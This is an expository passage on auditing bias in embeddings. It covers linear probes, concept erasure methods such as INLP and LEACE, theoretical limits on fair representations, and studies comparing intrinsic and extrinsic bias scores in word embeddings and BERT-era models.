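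An auditor can run the same experiment on the résumé ranker by deleting sex from the embeddings and checking whether the shortlist changes. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argue in *Choose Your Lenses* that extrinsic measures, such as a true positive rate gap, are better suited than intrinsic ones to determining whether a change matters to anyone. A third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures.

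### When a weak result means little

A probe can also miss an attribute that the encoder represents clearly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age. On counterfactual pairs, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. On 300 sentences meant to resemble realistic text, only 30% of which mentioned the attribute, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Hai and Li report an overall range of 0.55 to 0.75 for realistic text, with the low end coming from smaller samples and sparser mentions.

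They explain the fall by dilution. Picture the embeddings of sentences about men and about women as two clouds whose centres are a distance $s$ apart, in units of the clouds' spread. Sentences that mention neither form a third cloud halfway between. If a share $\alpha$ of sentences carries a marker such as "he" or "she", the best possible AUROC is

$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

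where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The terms cover the pairs in which both sentences carry a marker, one does, or neither does. The models' clouds were so far apart ($s$ between 8 and 40) that both values of $\Phi$ are practically 1. With $\alpha=0.3$, the sum is $0.09+0.42+0.245=0.755$, a little above what the trained probes achieved. Almost all of the fall therefore comes from the unmarked sentences, about which the best probe can only guess.

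This result is weaker evidence about real text than it seems, because the "realistic" sentences also came from templates, and Hai and Li labelled the unmarked ones at random, so no probe could have classified them. To measure how neutral the unmarked sentences were, they also trained a probe only on marked sentences. It could distinguish stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations in unmarked sentences, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. In a real corpus, where unmarked sentences about nurses more often concern women, the formula would not hold as it stands.

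Hai and Li propose curvature as a further mechanism. If embeddings lie on a curved surface, a linear probe can use only the straight-line distance between groups, which stops growing once the groups are on opposite sides. Their formula worked on artificial spheres, but their curvature estimates for real language models are too rough to support more than a qualitative point.

The theory is useful for interpreting null results. With 300 test sentences, even an ideal probe can't reliably beat chance unless at least about 5% or 6% of the sentences mention the attribute, however far apart the groups are. Below that limit, an auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. A perfect score on counterfactual pairs doesn't help compare encoders either, because any separation above about 4 produces it.

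### Subtracting a direction

Concept erasure changes the embeddings so that a given kind of probe can no longer read the attribute. Developers use it to reduce bias, and researchers use it to test whether a model depends on an attribute. The simplest version removes one direction. If $g$ is a gender direction of length 1, then

$$x'=x-(x\cdot g)\,g$$

Removing the component along $g=(1,0)$ changes the embedding (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). Every edited word then has the same position along $g$, so a bias score based on $g$ is exactly zero.

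In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined what gender bias remained in two debiased word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had produced the first by removing the gender direction from the Google News embedding. Zhao and colleagues had produced the second by training a version of GloVe to concentrate gender in a single number, which users could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg recorded each word's former bias, meaning its position on the line from "she" to "he" before debiasing.

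One test of debiased embeddings used the 500 words that had been most male-biased and the 500 that had been most female-biased, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm sorted them into two groups without seeing the labels, and the groups matched the words' original bias for 92.5% of words in the Google News embedding and 85.6% in GloVe. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Subtracting a direction barely changes the distances between most pairs of words, so words with the same stereotype stay close together.

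| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match former bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of a profession's former bias with its number of male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Former bias recovered by a nonlinear classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

For the last row, Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Three association tests with men's and women's names also remained significant in both embeddings. They concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

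Some of this similarity reflects subject matter. The extreme words included "breastfeeding" and "watercolors" on one side and "teammates" and "knee surgery" on the other, and an embedding should not put them all together. But a résumé-ranking head trained on past hiring decisions can still learn to favour one set of subjects, and so favour men, without using the direction from "she" to "he".

### Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE

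If gender is spread over many directions, an obvious remedy is to keep deleting them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call their version iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute.
2. Delete the direction given by the probe's weights from every embedding, which leaves that probe with nothing to work on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains. It usually finds another direction that partly predicts the attribute.
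4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the commonest group.

On GloVe, 35 rounds cut a linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds, which learn their directions from data, reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while ten directions from hand-picked pairs like "mother" and "father" reduced it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues then repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The gendered clusters and the significant associations with names had disappeared, but the correlation between a profession's former bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. An MLP could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used now did no better than chance, so an auditor who tried only that one would have missed the remaining gender information.

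INLP also deletes many directions. In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 probes on BERT's 768-number embeddings, deleting one direction for each probe. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that deleting a single direction is enough for two groups. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same mean embedding.

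One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear probe's average score for a group equals its score at the group's mean embedding. If the two groups have the same mean, they therefore get the same average score. Training penalises errors with a convex loss, so replacing a group's scores with their average never increases the expected penalty. The best linear probe therefore ignores the embedding and gives everyone the same score.

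This explains an earlier finding in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022): deleting just the direction between the two group means protected gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) goes a step further and finds the edit that moves the embeddings least, on average, while making the means equal. It first "whitens" the embeddings, stretching and rotating the space until they vary equally in every direction. It then deletes the direction between the group means and undoes the whitening:

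$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $W$ whitens the representation, $P$ picks out the direction to delete, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, while INLP removed 360 without fully erasing them.

The smaller edit also allows better tests of whether a model uses a property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP, so those cases gave no evidence that the property itself mattered. This did not happen with LEACE or with deletion of the mean difference. Such collateral damage makes the size of Elazar and colleagues' part-of-speech effect uncertain, but it can't explain their result on phrase boundaries, where deletion did almost nothing.

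### Two rings

A nonlinear probe can succeed completely despite the guarantee against linear probes. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Group A's embeddings are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on (−4, 0), and group B's around a circle of radius 3 centred on (4, 0). Before erasure, the vertical line x = −1 separates the two groups perfectly.

Subtracting each group's mean from its own embeddings centres both circles on (0, 0), with the small ring inside the large one. Any linear score then has an AUROC of 0.5, because each ring is symmetric about the centre. But the squared distance from the centre is 1 for everyone in group A and 9 for everyone in group B, so a small neural network can easily learn to tell the groups apart.

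LEACE applies the same formula to everyone regardless of group, so it can't shift the groups separately. In this example it would delete the horizontal coordinate and leave heights between −1 and 1 for group A and between −3 and 3 for group B. Guessing "B" whenever the height falls outside −1 to 1, and "A" otherwise, would still be right for 89% of people if the groups were equally large. With 768 dimensions, LEACE deletes only one, and two rings in the other 767 could remain unchanged.

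The guarantee also applies to expected loss, not accuracy. A linear rule that cuts at a height of 1 would classify about 70% of people correctly by picking out part of the large ring. Ordinary training wouldn't produce this rule, because the convex loss is lowest when the probe's output doesn't depend on the embedding.

### What a passed erasure test certifies

An auditor who receives "erased" embeddings should ask which data were used to test the erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four frozen image encoders, using 85 pairings of an attribute to erase with a task to preserve, and its average results depended on the test used.

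| Probe after erasure | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The images used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear | New images | 0.54–0.55 |
| Best MLP | New images | 0.86–0.90 |

LEACE guarantees the 0.50 by construction, but only on the images used to fit it. The linear probe did slightly better than chance on new images because LEACE had estimated the group means from a sample, and the means of other people's embeddings differ a little.

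Equal means over a whole population can also hide differences within each profession. Suppose, for example, that women are 80% of nurses and 20% of surgeons, and that one number in the embedding is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. Its average is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. To equalise the averages while keeping the professions a full point apart, an eraser must place women 0.6 below men *in the same profession*. Female nurses would then have 0.4 and male nurses 1, so anyone who knew the profession could tell the sex from the number. He and colleagues proved more generally that when the attribute and the task are associated, an eraser that preserves a linear signal for the task can't equalise the groups both overall and within each class of the task. They found such leakage in both chest radiographs and photographs.

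A pass on the fitting data certifies only that, for those people and those group labels, no linear head trained with a convex loss could predict the attribute better than a constant guess. This guarantee doesn't cover a head with hidden layers, and it no longer holds if an adapter fine-tunes the encoder afterwards.

Erasing group membership also does not guarantee equal error rates, even for a linear head. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies and measured how well a linear head identified people's professions. With the original head, the gap in true positive rate between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the head to the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

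## What theory says a representation can guarantee

Fair representation learning aims for a stronger guarantee than LEACE gives, namely that any model built on the representation, linear or not, will treat the groups fairly. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) have an impartial party convert people's records into the representation, and vendors, who see nothing else, build whatever classifiers they like. Zemel and colleagues expected such a representation to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". If they were right, one audit of the representation could replace separate audits of every model built on it.

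Their method describes each person by a set of probabilities, one for each of a few prototypes (points that stand in for typical people). Training balances three aims: equal average probabilities in both groups, enough detail to roughly rebuild the original record, and good prediction of a known outcome.

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) trained the encoder against an adversary, a second network trained to predict group membership from the representation. They considered an indifferent vendor, which cares only about accuracy, and an adversarial vendor, which wants to discriminate. Protecting against the adversarial vendor is enough, because it can deliberately discriminate at least as much as an indifferent vendor does by accident.

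### A limit on every head

The guarantee rests on the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the distributions of embeddings for groups A and B. Then

$$d_{TV}(P_A,P_B)=\sup_E\,|P_A(E)-P_B(E)|$$

where $E$ ranges over all sets of embeddings. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

A head that shortlists or rejects people divides the possible embeddings into two sets. Call the shortlisted set $E$. The head's acceptance rate is $P_A(E)$ in group A and $P_B(E)$ in group B, so the two rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance between $P_A$ and $P_B$. If the distance is 0.1, no head can have acceptance rates more than 10 percentage points apart. This holds for a linear head, a deep network or a rule that someone writes by hand to discriminate. The two rings that linear probes couldn't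 tell apart have a distance of 1, so for them the bound allows any difference in acceptance rates.

Probes provide another way to express the same quantity. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy in group A and its accuracy in group B, and the best possible probe reaches

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{TV}(P_A,P_B)$$

or 55% in this example. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) gives the bound in this form, using the lowest achievable balanced error. The catch is that an auditor never has the best possible probe. A probe that reaches 55% shows that the distance is at least 0.1, and a better probe might reach 70%, which would raise the limit on the gap to at least 40 points.

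### The price in accuracy

Suppose that 60% of applicants in group A are qualified and 30% in group B. If a head shortlists 50% of group A, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group, since it has shortlisted too few people even if it chose them perfectly. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its true rate $p$ and its acceptance rate $q$. Adding up the two groups gives the bound that Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved:

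$$\text{Err}_A+\text{Err}_B\;\ge\;|p_A-p_B|-|q_A-q_B|\;\ge\;0.3-0.1=0.2$$

The two groups' error rates must therefore sum to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The head could shortlist 50% of group A and 40% of group B, misclassifying 10% of each, or it could classify everyone in group A correctly and misclassify 20% of group B. If group B is small, these errors barely affect overall accuracy in the second case, and the firm might not notice them.

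Real systems can be well above this minimum. Zhao and Gordon predicted from US census records whether a person earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. Without an adversary, the acceptance gap was 18.9 points and the error rates summed to 0.275. A fairly strong adversary cut the gap to 3.2 points and raised the sum only to 0.295. Making the adversary ten times stronger cut the gap by only another 0.4 points but raised the sum to 0.360.

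"Error" here means disagreement with the recorded outcomes. If the résumé firm's records of who was "qualified" are past managers' opinions, some of the 30-point difference may be due to prejudice, and disagreeing with that part may do no harm.

Requiring equalised odds makes the conflict worse. Suppose a head shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. It satisfies equalised odds but shortlists 56% of group A and 38% of group B. This 18-point gap is the difference in base rates (0.3) times the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.6). A head that satisfies equalised odds can therefore keep the acceptance gap within 10 points only if its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by no more than about 33 percentage points.

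Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved a general version for representations. If base rates differ, a representation with the same distribution in both groups, both overall and within each outcome class, carries no information about the outcome. Partial fairness is possible, and they derived the maximum predictive signal a representation can carry at a given level of unfairness. They also tested three existing methods of training fair encoders on census and criminal justice data. Most of the encoders fell well short of that limit, so better methods could still improve the tradeoff between fairness and prediction.

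### Where the guarantee fails

All these bounds concern one population. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, asked what a representation can guarantee when its designer doesn't know who will use it or for what.

Even demographic parity can fail when the population changes. Suppose an encoder outputs a single bit, which is 1 if an applicant has ten years' experience. In the designer's data, half the men and half the women have a 1, so the total variation distance is 0 and every head satisfies parity. A firm then advertises a senior post, and 70% of the men who apply have a 1, compared with 40% of the women. A head that shortlists the 1s now has a gap of 30 points. If every man who applied had a 1 and every woman a 0, the gap would be 100 points. Lechner and colleagues proved that every head has a worst case like this unless it gives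 everyone the same answer, because there is always a possible population in which it accepts everyone from one group and rejects everyone from the other.

The paper's own illustration is less convincing. It describes a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch where 80 people from the first group and 37 from the second apply for loans. But changing the sizes of the groups doesn't change the acceptance rate within either. Parity breaks only if the mix of people within a group changes, as it did for the senior post.

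The worst case is also extreme, and a modest shift does limited damage. By the triangle inequality, the new distance between the groups is at most the old distance plus the distances that the two groups' distributions have moved. In the example, the men moved by 0.2 and the women by 0.1, so the gap could not exceed 30 points. An old certificate can therefore still be of some use if the firm checks how much its applicants differ from the designer's.

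Equalised odds is harder to guarantee, because it depends on the true outcomes. Lechner and colleagues showed that without the task's labels no useful representation can guarantee it, even if the population never changes. In the designer's data, half of each group has a 1. If the qualified men for some job are those with a 1 and the qualified women are those with a 0, a head that shortlists the 1s accepts every qualified man and no qualified woman. It satisfies parity perfectly, but its true positive rate gap is 100 percentage points. A designer who has the labels can prevent this, but only for the task they came from. Madras and colleagues gave the labels to the adversary, which then had to tell the groups apart among people with the same outcome, and proved that the best adversary's score limits the equalised odds gap of any head.

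A designer who knows two tasks may still be unable to protect both. Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation can allow perfect prediction on two different tasks and also ensure that every head satisfies equalised odds on both, unless each task has equal base rates in the two groups. (Two tasks with exactly opposite labels are also an exception, which is missing from the theorem as stated.) Suppose that 60% of men and 30% of women are qualified for one job, and that half of each group is qualified for another, independently of the first. If someone used the perfect head for the first job to fill the second, it would accept 60% of the men who are qualified for the second job but only 30% of the qualified women, which violates equalised odds.

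No sensible employer would do this, and a perfect head for the second job would automatically satisfy equalised odds. The theorem concerns protection against every possible head, including malicious and absurd ones. Lechner and colleagues distinguish malicious users from those who only want accuracy and those who actively want fairness, but this theorem covers only malicious users. It also requires perfect accuracy, and they left the trade-off for imperfect heads to later work.

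### A guarantee for unknown tasks

*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) seems to prove that a representation can limit unfairness on tasks unknown to its designer, by seven fairness measures at once, including parity and equalised odds. The guarantee depends on two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the groups. The second, $\beta$, measures how badly the representation separates people with different outcomes on the task. At $\beta=0$ a head can predict the outcome perfectly, and at $\beta=1$ it may do no better than chance.

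If both numbers are 0, all seven measures of unfairness are 0. When the representation predicts the outcome perfectly, no qualified person shares an embedding with an unqualified one, so the space divides into a qualified and an unqualified region. If men and women have the same distribution over the whole space, they also have the same distribution within each region, so no head can treat qualified men and qualified women differently. The one-bit encoder failed because its bit did not separate qualified people from unqualified ones.

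When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small but not 0, each measure of unfairness is at most a constant times the larger of the two. The constant depends on the base rates and group sizes, and Shen and colleagues compute the exact limit by linear programming.

Three assumptions reconcile this with the impossibility results. Shen and colleagues assume that the population doesn't shift, which rules out the senior-post example. They promise little for tasks that the representation predicts badly, which rules out the example of the men with 1s and the women with 0s. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can both be 0 only if the base rates are equal, which is the exception that Lechner and colleagues allow. Shen and colleagues defend the restriction to predictable tasks by arguing that nobody is likely to deploy a head that predicts badly. This seems optimistic, since a firm may well deploy a mediocre résumé ranker to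 save time.

The guarantee is also often too loose to use. Shen and colleagues trained encoders without task labels, then trained ordinary heads on them. The table gives results for two datasets. The groups are men and women in the census data, and red and white objects in MPI3D, which contains photographs of objects on a robot arm. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Task | Probe's balanced accuracy on group | Head's balanced accuracy on task | Acceptance gap, guaranteed limit | Acceptance gap, observed | True positive rate gap, guaranteed limit | True positive rate gap, observed |
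|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income | 57.3% | 68.1% | 14.6 | 2.9 | 100 | 3.8 |
| MPI3D, shape | 50.7% | 84.6% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 33.6 | 0.7 |
| MPI3D, size | 50.7% | 86.8% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 29.2 | 1.2 |
| MPI3D, background | 50.7% | 96.1% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |

On the census data, the limit on the true positive rate gap is 100 points, the largest gap possible, so it guarantees nothing. The observed gap fell from 9.6 points to 3.8, but the head's balanced accuracy also fell, from 81.1% to 68.1%. The limits are useful only for the photographs, where colour is independent of everything a head might predict, a condition that social data rarely meet.

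Even with a tight limit, an auditor would still need data from the downstream task, because estimating $\beta$ and the base rates takes labelled examples. An encoder's provider can publish the formula in advance, but only someone with the résumé firm's data can calculate the limit for that firm. The estimate of $\alpha$ also depends on a probe, so a stronger probe could loosen every limit in the table.

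### The case against a fair language model

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go further than Lechner and colleagues. They argue that a general-purpose large language model (LLM) cannot satisfy even one nontrivial measure of fairness from these technical frameworks, and that better methods would not change this. Their argument has four main premises.

Unawareness is the idea that a model is fair if it never sees sensitive attributes. A bank can delete the gender column from a table, but gender, nationality and religion appear throughout the billions of pages of text used to train a language model, and nobody can remove them all. Removing them would also damage the text, as it would if "Portugal" were cut from a story about a woman's travels in South America. Even without explicit mentions, language models can guess a writer's age, location and gender from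 Reddit posts. The premise that language models can't be unaware is therefore sound, but it gives little support to the conclusion that they can't be fair, because a model can have equal error rates across groups without being unaware.

The next premise concerns content producers. A search engine can distribute visits fairly among websites, but a language model that explains how to roast coffee beans may send them no visitors. This is a problem for publishers, but it has little to do with how an encoder represents social groups.

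The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that different uses have different and conflicting needs. A lender may have to ignore gender, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some use would make the model useless. Anthis and colleagues also cite Lechner and colleagues' result about shifting populations, and point out that a corpus of web text has no identifiable target population. This is a strong argument against a single standard of fairness for every use. It is weaker against a limited claim, such as a bound on the acceptance gap for résumés in one country, because the theorem allows arbitrary shifts and real ones may be small.

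The last premise is that fairness does not compose, meaning that a system built from two fair components can be unfair. Anthis and colleagues credit Dwork and Ilvento (2019) with making this point most explicitly. Suppose two encoders each output one bit, and each bit is 1 for half the men and half the women. Either bit alone reveals nothing about sex. But if a man's two bits always match and a woman's always differ, a firm that uses both encoders can identify everyone's sex. Lechner and colleagues built an eight-person example of this kind, in which neither feature alone allows any violation of equalised odds, but the two together allow the largest possible violation.

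Zemel and colleagues called their representation "composable", which is true when a second model receives *only* the output of the first. The second model can't increase the total variation distance between the groups, because processing data never adds information about who belongs to which group. Chaining models therefore preserves the bound on that distance. The bound can fail when a system adds another source of information, such as a second encoder or an applicant's postcode, as commercial systems routinely do.

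Together, the premises make a good case that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair for every use. They don't show that every model is equally unfair, or that no model can be fair enough for a particular job. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that how far real systems can satisfy fairness measures remains an open question.

### Certificates and audits

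A certificate has to cover every head, task and population that a customer might bring. The theorems rule out such a certificate for any useful encoder, and the usual way of distributing pretrained models creates further problems. In Zemel and colleagues' setup, vendors saw only the cleaned representation, but the résumé firm has the original résumés and can feed them to another model. The discussion forum's fine-tuning changes its encoder, so any certificate for the original no longer applies.

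Passing more tests doesn't certify that a representation is fair either. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one. They allow an exception for limited classes of criteria. For example, 768 tests are enough to certify equality for every linear combination of 768 numbers, which is why LEACE erasure can come with a guarantee for linear probes.

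An auditor can prove that an encoder permits severe discrimination without covering every case or seeing any product built on it. If a probe identifies applicants' sex from their embeddings with 90% balanced accuracy, the total variation distance between the two sexes' embedding distributions is at least 0.8. Someone could deploy that probe as a head, and it would accept the two sexes at rates 80 percentage points apart.

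The auditor can train ordinary heads on a sample of likely tasks to find out whether an ordinary firm would end up with a gap close to that one. Madras and colleagues did this with insurance claims and doctors' records from more than 60,000 patients. They trained an encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70, using labels for the risk of death. They then froze the encoder and trained heads to predict ten kinds of insurance claim whose labels it had never seen. On seven of the ten tasks, its heads had the smallest equalised odds gap of the five methods compared. On average, the gap was about 20% smaller than when a model predicted the claims directly from the original data. An encoder trained with a penalty only on unfair predictions of the risk of death gave no such benefit on new tasks.

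No theorem guaranteed the result for those ten tasks, and it may not hold at another insurer because the patients all came from one dataset. But a provider could run the same kind of test before releasing an encoder, and a customer could repeat the most relevant part on its own applicants. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations tied to particular uses. They also want developers to share data on how people use their models, which would help an upstream auditor choose the tasks.

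## Comparing upstream and downstream scores in text models

A provider who trains heads on sample tasks before releasing an encoder is already doing downstream work. Auditing upstream would save much more effort if a score computed from the encoder alone, such as an association test, predicted the gaps that later appear in products. To check whether it does, researchers collect a set of models, give each model an intrinsic and an extrinsic bias score, and correlate the two. Most of them use Pearson's correlation coefficient:

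$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the intrinsic score of model $i$, $y_i$ is its extrinsic score, and the bars mark averages. If models with above-average intrinsic scores tend to have above-average extrinsic scores, $r$ is positive, with a maximum of 1. $r^2$ is the share of the variation in extrinsic scores that a linear fit to the intrinsic scores explains, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

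### Reading a correlation, or its absence

A correlation near zero is what we would expect if bias did not transfer, but it also has duller explanations. Noise in either score pulls the correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning how well each score correlates with a repeat of the same measurement. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.39.

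The two scores may also measure different kinds of bias. An encoder's tendency to place women's names near family words has no obvious bearing on whether a filter misses abuse aimed at women. A correlation is also harder to detect with few models, since $r$ has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level with five models, compared with 0.46 with 19. And if the models barely differ in their downstream gaps, the intrinsic score has almost no variation to predict.

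A strong correlation between upstream and downstream scores is also ambiguous, because it can come from stereotypes that the pretraining text and the task data share. Steed and colleagues found support for this explanation when they altered pretrained models directly.

### Word embeddings pushed both ways

Most later work starts from a 2020 comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. They trained word embeddings with two methods, word2vec and fastText. Unlike word2vec, fastText also uses fragments of words, so its embedding of "childish" depends partly on "child" and "ish".

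"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" pushed word embeddings both towards and away from stereotype to get a wide range of scores on WEAT, an association test for embeddings. One method removed up to 5% of the training text. Removing sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" weakened the stereotype, and removing sentences about talented male housekeepers strengthened it. The other method edited finished embeddings with Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of words together or apart. It could move "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper", or do the reverse. The paper also checked that both methods moved whole clusters of words, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that some debiasing was superficial.

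They then froze each embedding and trained a standard network on it for one of three tasks:

- **English coreference resolution**, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a collection in which some pronouns match the stereotype for an occupation and others go against it.
- **English hate-speech detection** on Twitter. They labelled 10,000 test tweets by hand according to whether the target was male, female or neither.
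- **Spanish hate-speech detection** on Twitter, with labels for tweets aimed at women and at migrants.

The researchers measured a precision gap and a recall gap for each system. In hate-speech detection, precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful, and recall is the true positive rate. They plotted the hundreds of models in 32 scatterplots, one for each combination of task, association test, embedding method and gap.

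No pattern held across all the comparisons. The clearest relationship was in coreference, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps for word2vec but no significant correlation for fastText. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the relationship to be clearest in coreference, because WinoBias and the association tests both concern careers. If the embedding for "she" moves closer to the one for "farmer", a system should link the two words more easily.

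In English hate speech, the plots showed no overall relationship between upstream and downstream scores. When they were split by editing method, a higher WEAT score was associated with a larger recall gap among embeddings edited after training, but with a smaller gap among those whose training text had been changed. Before any editing, fastText embeddings gave precision 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women, while word2vec embeddings gave precision 4 points lower.

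The Spanish results were even weaker. For women, WEAT did not correlate positively with either gap, and with fastText it had a moderate negative correlation with the precision gap. For migrants, WEAT had one positive correlation under narrow conditions, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought was probably noise. They had fewer data points in Spanish, partly because its many inflected forms made the embeddings harder to edit.

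The researchers changed the embeddings and left the task data alone, so shared stereotypes can't explain the positive result for word2vec. That result is modest evidence of transfer for word2vec. The other results show that changing a WEAT score doesn't reliably change a gap. Embeddings may still affect gaps, because the edits targeted lists of 200 to 400 words and a hate-speech detector relies on many others.

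### BERT and its contemporaries

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues doubted that more complicated models would behave better. Several groups tested this in 2021 and 2022 on BERT, GPT-2 and similar models, which are now mainly of historical interest.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) scored 19 pretrained models. Their main intrinsic scores were CEAT, the version of WEAT that uses real sentences, and the probability test of Kurita and colleagues. They fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments in two datasets, Jigsaw and HateXplain, and measured how often the models flagged harmless comments that mentioned each group as toxic. They also tested the models that could generate text on BOLD, which has a model continue sentences from Wikipedia, and scored the continuations for toxicity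 and sentiment.

The 24 correlations for gender, race and religion ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 11 were positive. The highest was between the probability test's score for race and false-alarm gaps on HateXplain. The same score correlated at −0.37 with false-alarm gaps on Jigsaw, although both tasks involve flagging abusive comments.

All these numbers are hard to interpret because Cao and colleagues computed a score for every group in each model and then took the variance across groups, which doesn't show which groups scored higher. A model that associates Muslims with unpleasant words but wrongly flags comments about Christians would therefore count as consistent.

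They then tested whether mismatched notions of bias were the cause. CEAT normally measures groups' associations with pleasant and unpleasant words, so they replaced these with non-toxic and toxic ones. The table shows the correlations between CEAT and each downstream measure before and after the change.

| Downstream measure | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after | Religion, before | Religion, after |
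|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw false alarms | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| HateXplain false alarms | −0.12 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| BOLD toxicity | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| BOLD sentiment | −0.03 | −0.46 | 0.67 | −0.18 | −0.42 | 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose, and the correlations with sentiment fell for gender and race. This is good evidence that the notion of bias matters, but weaker evidence for upstream auditing, because Cao and colleagues picked the toxic words from comments in the Jigsaw dataset. An auditor who can choose words this way already knows what the downstream task is. Other repairs had less effect. Comparing the same racial groups upstream and downstream, or using the same source of sentences for both, raised correlations by 0.20 to 0.27, but the new values were close to zero and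 had p-values between 0.56 and 0.98.

The downstream scores were also noisy. The researchers raised GPT-2's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0.5 to 1.0. The share of generated sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%, even though the model itself was the same.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, created more models to compare by debiasing seven models in three ways each, for a total of 28 including the originals. They computed intrinsic scores from the sentence pairs in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The downstream tasks were predicting people's occupations from their biographies, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence implies another. In the last task, a biased model might judge that "The accountant ate a bagel" implies that a man ate one.

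The comparison used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of models that two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Before fine-tuning, the nine values ran from −0.20 to 0.53, and two were significant. The highest, between StereoSet and sentence similarity, means that the two scores ranked about three in four pairs the same way. After fine-tuning, only one value was still significant, at 0.38, although agreement might have been expected to improve because the encoder had by then absorbed some of the task data. These tests overstate significance because they treat four versions of the same model as independent models.

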